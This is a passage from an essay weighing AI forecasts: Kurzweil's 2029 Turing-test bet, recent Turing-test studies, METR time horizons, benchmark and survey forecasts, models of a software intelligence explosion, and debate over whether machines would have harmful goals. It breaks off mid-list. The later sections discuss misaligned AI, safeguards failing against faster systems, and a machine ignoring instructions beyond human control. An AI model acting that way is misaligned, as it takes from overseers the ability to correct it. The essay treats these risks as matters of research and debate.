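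His defenders sometimes say he is right but early. If his predictions come true ten years late, human-level AI moves from 2029 to 2039. If they take twice as long as he expects, the thirty years from 1999 become sixty, and the date moves to 2059. The grades can't support either correction, because his errors don't follow a single pattern. Virtual reality is still far behind his schedule, while conversation by computer may be on time.

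### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil's most important prediction is that a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In 2002 he and Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet $20,000 on whether this would happen. According to *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

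The terms, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), are much stricter than those of most Turing tests:

1. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral, chooses three judges and three human contestants.
2. Each judge exchanges text messages with the computer and with each of the three people, for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of conversation.
3. Each judge then decides whether each contestant is a human or a machine, and ranks all four from least to most human.
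4. The computer passes if at least two judges take it for a human and its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the people.

The contestants may invent their life stories, and the committee's main duty is to prevent cheating. Kapor's representative can press for judges who know how to detect a machine.

The bet runs until the end of 2029. Kurzweil has so far been strict about what counts as passing the Turing test. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil tried the program, found it lacking and posted the transcript. He expected a long period of doubtful claims before a real pass.

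In a film Kurzweil made, an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil writes that Kapor would then win their bet, but that his own vision would still have been "essentially correct", because Kapor implied that Kurzweil was wrong by centuries.

Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, whether Kurzweil would win his bet. In October 2025 they gave him an 85% chance.

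### What recent Turing tests found

AI systems now pass short versions of the Turing test. In the best-known experiments, by Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen at UC San Diego, judges chatted with a person and a machine at the same time and had five minutes to say which was which. Random guessing would be right about half the time. Judges facing OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were right in 24% of 147 games with one group of participants and 31% of 107 games with another. Erika Johnson reports that, overall, 73% of judges mistook the machine for the human.

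The model did this only when Jones and Bergen told it to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In an earlier experiment, where judges talked to one contestant at a time, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were prompted to be young, sassy and bad at maths. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) compares that character with Eugene Goostman and suggests that it may have swayed judges in a similar way. The paper also objects to the five-minute limit in the games with two contestants, which leaves about two and a half minutes for each, compared with two hours in the Kapor bet.

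Jones and Bergen later ran 396 games of 15 minutes each, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges identified GPT-5 correctly 41% of the time, so it still passed, but by a smaller margin than GPT-4.5. The longer games may have helped the judges, or GPT-5 may be worse at imitating people, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Jones told UC San Diego that it is "relatively easy" to prompt these models to seem human.

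Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit. They also ran the game that Turing described first, in which a man pretends to be a woman, because Turing's standard was whether judges are wrong as often when a machine plays as when the man does. After exclusions, they had 37 trials of each game, and only one judge mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. They conclude that claims of a pass are premature, but GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about the systems of 2026. The study is valuable for its method, which researchers could repeat with a newer model.

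In September 2026, *Cultural Competence in Context* reported a test in Finnish. The researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final answers were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The identification ratio (right answers minus wrong answers, divided by the number of games) was 0.03, where guessing would give 0. With so few games, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. The judges may have been no better than guessing, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate ability to spot the machine.

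None of these experiments meets the terms of the bet, but they make a 2029 pass look much more likely than it did in 2002. Metaculus opened the question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* in 2022. In February 2025, the typical forecast was December 2028. By October it had moved only slightly, to May 2029, with the middle half of the forecasts running from November 2026 to October 2033.

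Passing the Turing test would matter less now than Kurzweil and Kapor assumed. According to a *Science* article described in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, researchers largely gave up the test as a formal benchmark years ago. A system may meet the terms of the bet and still be unable to do most jobs.

### Whether forecasters share a bias

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, from a database going back to 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. Predictions were commonly fifty years apart, so he and Sotala thought the experts could not be forecasting well.

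Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular explanations for bad forecasts. The first, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive at the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate a life expectancy for 55 of the forecasters, and only 12 of them (22%) had chosen a date within five years of their expected death.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tried a different test on a later version of the data. If the law held, older forecasters would expect AI much sooner than younger ones, because they have less time left. The correlation between age and the predicted wait was −0.017, which is close to zero. AI Impacts adds that the law might still apply to predictions of mind uploading or the singularity, which would offer a more direct route to survival than human-level AI. Pattie Maes, one of the people the law is named after,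 reportedly found a strong pattern for uploading, but her data have not survived. The group result also can't rule out the bias in an individual forecaster such as Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and will be 81 in 2029, the year he predicts for human-level AI.

The second explanation is that forecasters always put AI 15 to 25 years away, which is close enough to sound important and far enough to protect their reputations. This explanation fit the data better than the first. Armstrong and Sotala found a wait of 16 to 25 years in 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. They concluded that experts were no better at predicting AI than anyone else.

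That conclusion came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how someone had reached a prediction, not whether the person was an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and Brooks were all counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Armstrong then regrouped the data and calculated the share of each group that had predicted a wait of 10 to 25 years. It was 54% for researchers working specifically on general AI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. So some groups do tend to predict a wait of that length, though the data are sparse, and people who choose to work on general AI probably expected it to arrive soon even before they started.

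The 2012 paper's distinction between grind and insight is more useful. People can forecast grind, meaning steady work by many engineers, but not insight. Moore's law is the best example of predictable grind. Proving a famous conjecture takes insight, so mathematicians seldom say when someone will do it. Armstrong and Sotala complained that forecasters who extrapolate hardware trends to a date for AI usually don't show that it can be built without insight.

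### Time horizons

Until recently nobody could check progress towards machine intelligence between the forecast and its date. Since 2025 the research organisation METR has published a measure that helps with this, the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then lets AI systems try the same tasks. For each system it fits a curve of roughly this form:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

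Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *β* is 1, the chance reaches 80% only on tasks a quarter as long as *h*. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long the AI spends on it.

The first four figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the fifth from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), and the last from METR's running tracker.

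| System | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The growth looks exponential, but its measured rate depends on the starting year. METR's January 2026 data give a doubling time of 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Two months later METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent systems by up to 20%.

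The choice among METR's three growth rates changes the date by only about a year. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from the 12 hours of February 2026. Systems would reach it in early 2027 at the fastest rate and in early 2028 at the slowest. The larger uncertainty is whether the measure is still meaningful at that length. METR says it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its present tasks. The measure also uses a 50% success rate, which would be too low for most jobs. And METR's tasks have clear goals and scorable results, while a month of real work usually involves changing instructions and other people.

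### An index and two benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, is a broader measure that combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. It uses a method from educational testing that gives each system a capability score *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. A system's expected result on a benchmark depends on *C* − *D*. Because the benchmarks overlap in the systems they cover, Epoch can compare systems that were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary, so a score of 160 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 80.

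On Epoch's index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, scored 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by 9.4 points a year over the first 21 months and 14.1 points a year over the next 21. Epoch also finds that progress sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since. This gives some support to Kurzweil, who expects acceleration, but a single change of pace is just as consistent with two periods of steady progress as with continuous acceleration. The index becomes less informative when the best systems get nearly everything right, so Epoch has to keep adding harder tests.

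Individual benchmarks reach that point quickly. When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a set of 43 problems, and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch had corrected the problems in between, after finding errors in 42% of the whole FrontierMath collection.

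ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI system into small interactive environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The best AI score at launch in March 2026 was 0.5%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The 37-point gap between two set-ups on the same day is a good reason not to draw a trend line through such scores. Both tests went from almost impossible for AI to nearly solved in 14 months or less, but forecasters can't work out from either result when AI will be able to do a particular job.

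### The current forecasts

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is the best-known recent forecast from risk-focused writers. It is a month-by-month story in which AI companies have a "superhuman coder" by March 2027. But Kokotajlo's own median estimate was 2028 when the scenario came out, and some of his co-authors expected it to take longer.

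In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group put progress on the measurable quantities at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace and judged most of the descriptive predictions for 2025 to be on schedule. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the pace, it would take 35 months and arrive around March 2028. This is a better kind of record than Kurzweil's because the forecasters reported and measured a shortfall within a year, although they graded their own work, as he did.

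The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Newspapers tend to drop the assumption. If the chance of arrival before 2100 is 80%, and half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of arrival by 2050 is only about 40%, so the overall chance must reach 50% later. The calculation is approximate because it combines the medians of two questions. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

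In autumn 2023, AI Impacts ran the largest survey, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the same question was asked a year earlier, the combined forecast was 2060.

| Forecast | When made | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 1999, since repeated | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 |
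| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | AI matches the best programmers, faster and cheaper | March 2027, in the scenario |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | July 2026 | One system passes a basic Turing test, a language test, a school maths exam and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, long Turing test | October 2025 | AI fools informed judges who try to catch it out | May 2029 |
| Metaculus, general AI | July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, answers exam questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
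| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, tasks | Autumn 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, occupations | Autumn 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

### How much the definitions explain

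The AI Impacts survey provides the clearest evidence that definitions matter. Its dates for when machines could do every task and every occupation are 69 years apart, although the respondents came from the same profession and answered in the same months. The gap is hard to justify, since an occupation consists of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Part of the gap must come from the wording. People asked about occupations may picture surgeons and judges and consider whether anyone would let a machine replace them, even though the question is only about what is feasible.

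Metaculus forecasters expect general AI about four years after "weakly general" AI. The general AI question also requires a robot that can assemble a model car, and progress has been slower in robotics than in text. A forecaster who expects the other requirements to be met by 2029 could still predict 2032 because of the robotics requirement.

Definitions can't fully explain why the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a date 18 years later than the Metaculus forecast for general AI. The institute leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier. Its definition is demanding in every other respect, because a system could pass all of Metaculus's tests and still be a poor lawyer. The rest of the difference probably comes from who makes the forecasts. Metaculus attracts volunteers with a strong interest in AI, while the institute recruits its panel and includes many who doubt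 that recent progress will carry over to whole occupations.

AI has already reached the human level if the definition is loose enough. Johnson describes a comment in *Nature* in which four academics at UC San Diego argued that, by reasonable standards, general AI has arrived. They and the institute's median expert could agree completely about what present systems can and can't do and still differ by a quarter of a century about when AI reaches the human level.

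### The date, the trend and the route

Kurzweil calls the future of information technology predictable. This could mean that he foresaw the date of machine intelligence, the growth in the inputs to it, or how people would build it.

Metaculus's forecast for a demanding Turing test falls in the year Kurzweil named in 1999. Moravec's first forecast and the end of Vinge's range were within a year of that year, but all three men reasoned from hardware, so their agreement doesn't count as three independent successes. Still, people who took the growth of computing seriously came closer to present opinion than those who ignored it.

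Kurzweil's forecast for computing was partly right. Computing became vastly cheaper, but in 2026 a dollar buys several hundred times less of it than his formula gives. Companies made up for the shortfall by spending far more, which his argument for 2029 did not require. He was mostly wrong about how machine intelligence would be built. He argued that he would win the bet because reverse-engineering the brain would show programmers how to build a mind, but the systems that now fool judges for 15 minutes came from training on huge amounts of text.

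If he wins in 2029, he will have been right about the date even though his argument for it failed at two steps. A sympathetic reader can say that the details never mattered, because cheap computing lets people try many methods and one was bound to work. That theory is reasonable and may be true, but he didn't use it to calculate the date, and it gives no reason to choose 2029 over 2019 or 2049.

Two short-term forecasts based on measured trends got the direction of progress right but the rate wrong. In early 2025, METR's long-run figure was a doubling of the time horizon about every seven months. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, that would have given 3.3 hours by February 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12, nearly four times as long. *AI 2027* predicted that each doubling would come faster than the last, and by its authors' own grading, the pace it predicted was too fast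 by about half over a single year.

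## How fast AI would improve past human level

Optimists and risk-focused writers can agree on when machines will reach the human level and still disagree about how fast they will improve after that. Kurzweil predicts a gap of 16 years between human-level AI and the singularity. Many risk-focused writers think machines could go from human level to far beyond it within a year or two.

Speed matters because mistakes take time to correct. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a slightly superhuman system can withdraw the system, work out the cause and train the next one differently, but this takes months. Passing a law usually takes longer. If much more capable systems arrive in the meantime, safeguards that worked on the old system may fail on the new one. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) add that many proposed rules apply to systems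 trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Such rules could miss a system that became dangerous through better software on the same chips.

### Good's argument and Bostrom's formula

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. But his argument doesn't establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. If each redesign produced half the gain of the one before, an endless series of redesigns would add only twice the first gain in total.

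Bostrom put both considerations into a formula in *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = effort applied ÷ difficulty of further gains

He calls the effort "optimization power" and the difficulty "recalcitrance". Effort includes both the amount and the quality of design work, whether people or machines do it. Once a machine does most of the work on its own design, effort grows with the machine's intelligence. If the difficulty then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If the difficulty falls, growth is faster than exponential.

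Bostrom thought an explosive rise was likely, but the formula alone doesn't support that, because neither of its quantities has an agreed unit. The formula is useful for identifying what a forecaster has to estimate.

### A model of software feedback

Eth and Davidson replace Bostrom's notion of difficulty with a number that researchers can estimate from past progress. They imagine AI that can do all the work of AI research and ask how fast its software would improve without more chips. Software here means everything except the hardware, including the network's design, training method and data. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research, whether they run twice as many AI researchers or the same number of better ones.

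The key quantity, *r*, is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. To double the software once, the total has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the one before, but there is twice as much research capacity to do it, so

time for a doubling = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> × time for the previous doubling

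If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, each later doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. The total time for infinitely many doublings is about 41 months. The first thousandfold improvement takes nearly 40 months, and the second takes about five weeks. If *r* is 0.5 and the first doubling still takes 12 months, each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and a thousandfold improvement takes about 1,000 years.

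| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | First three doublings, months | Time to improve a thousandfold | End of the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 12, 24, 48 | about 1,000 years | never |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 12, 16, 22 | 53 years | never |
| 1 | the same | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | never |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 12, 8.5, 6 | 3.3 years | 41 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 12, 7.6, 4.8 | 2.7 years | 32 months |

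When *r* is above 1, the model reaches infinity on a definite date, as in the equation that Kurzweil considered and rejected (his exponent *a* equals 2 − 1/*r*). Real software would stop improving at some limit set by the chips. Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall as that limit approaches, but nobody knows how far the limit is above the level of the first automated researchers. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) relied on interviews in which people guessed how far efficiency could rise. One of the two later conceded in a comment that the uncertainty is much wider than their simulation allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

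Progress could also be very fast for a while when *r* is below 1, because automation would suddenly add many researchers. Training a leading AI system takes so much computing that the same chips can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Eth and Davidson expect that number to rise to many millions. Their rough guess is that so many extra researchers might cut the doubling time for software efficiency from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling took one month and *r* were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year before slowing down.

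The increase might be smaller at first. Early automated researchers might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect better software to shorten that time quickly.

### Estimates of *r*

People can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. For computer vision, Eth and Davidson report an estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Their best guess for AI software in general is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year. In the table above, that range corresponds to times from a thousand years down to a little over three years.

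Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate *r* at 1, the borderline value. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, and divide the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort. Their result depends on which measurement of efficiency they use. The estimates they list range from 1.5-fold a year, for the initial training of small models, to tenfold, for all the methods that go into a finished system. If research effort triples each year, *r* ranges from 0.4 (log 1.5 ÷ log 3) to 2.1 (log 10 ÷ log 3).

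An *r* above 1 is enough for an explosion only when AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, an improvement in AI adds less to the total effort, so *r* has to be higher. Cunningham and colleagues measure this effect with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a system's score rises by about 6.5 points when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). If *r* is 1, progress keeps accelerating without outside help only if those 6.5 points also multiply research effort by *e*, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

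They compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold.
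Reaching it would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, so the real feedback is probably weaker. But their conclusion also depends on *r* being 1. At 9% a point, an *r* of about 1.7 would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, and the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress implies an *r* of 2.1. They also believe each point now adds more to research than it used to, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

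Even if rapid improvement began, it might not last. AI may speed up only some parts of the work of improving AI, so progress would surge and then slow as the remaining parts held it back. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip. Progress might also accelerate only in work that computers can check easily, such as programming and mathematics, with little effect on the rest of the economy.

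### Experiments, chips and the pace of the world

Kurzweil expects AI to improve along a smooth curve before and after human level, with no threshold at which machines take over their own improvement, because he bases his dates on the price of computing. If AI can improve a great deal on the chips it already has, that price would no longer determine the speed of progress, and AI could improve faster than he predicts. A smooth curve is more plausible if progress in software depends on a growing supply of chips.

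Hawkins doubts that greater intelligence would quickly lead to greater knowledge. He argues that an intelligent machine has to learn by acting in the world. However fast it thinks, it still has to wait for a cell culture to grow or a patient to respond to a drug. This is a good reason to doubt that AI could master all of science within days of surpassing people. It is a weaker argument against a software explosion, because the experiments in AI research run on computers.

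Those experiments take time and computing power too. According to an Epoch estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If waiting for experiments takes up a quarter of a project, even infinitely fast thinkers could finish it only four times as quickly.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how AI companies' use of researchers and computing power changed with their relative price, to test whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. They found that more researchers can largely compensate if small experiments are enough, but if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, computing power limits progress however many researchers there are.

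Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training. The same chips could then run more of them and finish each one sooner, so computing power might become less of a bottleneck as the software improved. That answers part of the objection, but a very large research team has problems besides limited computing power.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that in the usual models, progress can be arbitrarily fast given enough researchers, which he finds implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to see the result of one change before choosing the next. Many calculations in an AI experiment likewise have to wait for earlier ones. Researchers also have to avoid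 repeating one another's work, which may be hard for copies of a single AI system because they share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

In Trammell's model, an explosion on fixed hardware still requires an *r* above 1, but the methods for dividing up research and combining the results also have to improve quickly. If they keep pace with the number of researchers, the explosion happens as before. If they improve somewhat more slowly, it takes longer, and if they improve more slowly still, growth speeds up but never accelerates indefinitely. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably cause a technological explosion, but he complains that nobody has measured how well research can be divided. He proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period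 to see when extra agents stop helping.

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes two feedback loops in addition to the one in software: AI could improve chip technology, and it could help produce more chips. These loops are likely to be slower because factories take time to build, but they could continue after software reaches its limits.

More capable AI could also speed up progress through an economic loop, by earning money that pays for further research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combined this loop with feedback between different fields of research. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors automated, growth became infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads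 fast enough. That condition is demanding, and sceptics mainly argue that it may not hold.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, expects a jump that doesn't depend on *r*. In *Foom and Doom* (2025), he argues that superhuman AI will come from a kind of AI that learns the way the brain does, not from large language models. Like Hawkins, he believes the cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm. People went from stone tools to spaceflight with essentially the same brains, so he thinks a programmer who found that algorithm would already have most of what a superhuman machine needs.

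Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, whereas he reads *AI 2027* as putting the same gap at millions of person-years. The hardware might also cost only a few thousand dollars per machine, if Carlsmith's preferred estimate of the brain's speed is right.

If Byrnes is right, the jump can't be predicted from measured trends in today's AI, because a method that seems to have little practical use could overtake all others within a couple of years. That also makes his forecast hard to test in advance.

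History is some evidence against Byrnes's scenario. Neural networks learned from examples in the 1980s but took about three decades of engineering and faster chips to overtake other methods at recognising images. Hawkins's group has made gradual progress over years of building software based on a theory of the cortex. Byrnes can reply that these methods needed so much work because they lacked the right algorithm. But his scenario also requires that language models don't automate AI research first. If they did, they might find the brain's algorithm themselves, and the world would already have changed a great deal by then.

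### AI doing AI research in 2026

Most figures for how much AI contributes to AI research come from the companies that sell it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

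Anthropic has also reported that it found no sustained twofold acceleration, which is compatible with the rise in Claude's share of the work to 26%. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to take over at least half of the work to double the speed this way. The calculation leaves out any help Claude gives with work that people lead.

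Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives larger numbers. Its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the amount of code is a poor guide to progress because AI makes code easy to produce. The company also compared Claude's decisions with its researchers' decisions about what to do next in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models of 2025. This comparison is more relevant to an intelligence explosion, because many sceptics expect judgement about which experiments to run to be the last part of research that AI masters.

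OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and choose the priorities. OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. A system that needs that much help is still far from the fully automated researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028.

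Evidence from outside the companies points to smaller gains. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. These estimates are also self-reported, and they may be wrong. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI tools had sped them up when the tools had actually slowed them down. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the experiment is better evidence about the reliability of surveys than about the effect of current AI.

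Epoch's index has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024, so it shows no sign of a recent explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why this is not conclusive. In its model, feedback can become strong enough to amplify itself before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be rapid without such feedback. Companies that share improvements can also cross the threshold for self-amplifying feedback together when none would cross it alone, so a forecaster who tracks only one company's results could miss it.

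In a small METR study in 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

Clark, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were also among more than 20 researchers who published a joint paper in September 2026. *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (Exame, 2026) reports their finding that, under some tentative extrapolations, AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. "Months-long" refers to how long the projects take people. How quickly AI could finish them also depends on how long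 the experiments take. Hinton and Bengio have warned about the dangers of AI for years, but Clark and Pachocki help to run companies that build it, so the paper shows that concern about speed extends beyond the industry's critics.

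## Whether intelligent machines would have dangerous goals

How fast AI improves past human level would matter much less if the machines had no reason to harm anyone. A machine has a goal if it chooses actions by how well they lead to a particular result, as a chess program chooses moves that lead to checkmate. It doesn't need to feel any desire. Researchers call a system aligned if its goals are the ones its builders intended, and misaligned if they are not.

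People could also do great harm with a perfectly obedient machine. Hawkins agrees, and calls AI a dangerous technology partly for that reason, but he denies that a machine would turn against people on its own.

### The old brain and the new brain

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins divides the brain into the neocortex, or "new brain", and everything else, the "old brain". The neocortex learns a model of the world. Fear, ambition and the will to survive come from the older parts, so engineers who copied only the neocortex would get intelligence without those drives. He compares the neocortex to a map, which has no goals of its own but which people can use for good or ill.

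He also expects builders to add safeguards, as carmakers do when they fit brakes that override the driver. He thinks a machine could pursue a harmful goal against people's wishes only if it accepted its first instruction but ignored every later one, and also controlled so much of the world's communications, production and transport that nobody could stop it. He considers both conditions unlikely.

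The writer and podcaster Sam Harris (2021) questioned Hawkins about AI risk in *The Future of Intelligence*. According to the blog post *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, Harris argued that machines would think so much faster than people that even their makers wouldn't understand what was happening inside them, leaving countless ways to stumble into danger. Hawkins replied that people who fear an existential threat "don't understand what intelligence is" and confuse it with the way humans have treated animals and one another. He expected something more like a smart computer, which would be harmless unless people "put some bad things in it".

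Soon afterwards, on Lex Fridman's podcast, Hawkins complained that Harris had relied on intuition, while he himself was describing a mechanism he understood and was building. He argued that a machine built like the neocortex can't decide to have goals of its own, just as a computer can't decide to add a register to itself, whatever program it runs.

The comparison works for hardware, but a computer's behaviour depends mostly on its software. Hawkins said in the same interview that he can't predict what people will do with a computer, including writing viruses. The neocortex also learns, and someone who understands exactly how it learns may still not know what it has learned.

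Many neuroscientists dislike the division into old and new brain, because birds and reptiles have a structure closely related to the neocortex, and because several "old" structures contribute to human thought. Byrnes, the physicist who expects a sudden jump to superintelligence, thinks Hawkins is broadly right but would divide the brain differently. He separates the parts that learn from scratch, including the neocortex and hippocampus, from those that steer the learning, including the hypothalamus and brainstem.

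Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the same arrangement. The learning parts of human and squirrel brains have much the same structure, but the steering parts reward different things, so people learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts. This supports Hawkins's claim that intelligence is separate from motivation. It also shows how much an animal's behaviour depends on the steering parts, which he proposes to leave out of intelligent machines.

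### Something has to supply the motivation

Hawkins accepts that a neocortex alone doesn't make a complete intelligent system. He told Fridman that such a system also needs some kind of body, physical or virtual, as well as goals and a sense of what to avoid. In his book he remarks that nobody would want to send robots to build a settlement on Mars and then find them lying in the sun all day.

Byrnes, who reviewed the book and agrees with much of its neuroscience, asks what would make the robots want to build the settlement. He starts from Hawkins's own picture of a hungry animal. The neocortex suggests two routes to food, one of which crosses a field where tigers live, and the old brain reacts to the thought of tigers by rejecting that route. Byrnes turns this into a design for a machine:

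1. A planner, modelled on the neocortex, imagines a course of action and its consequences.
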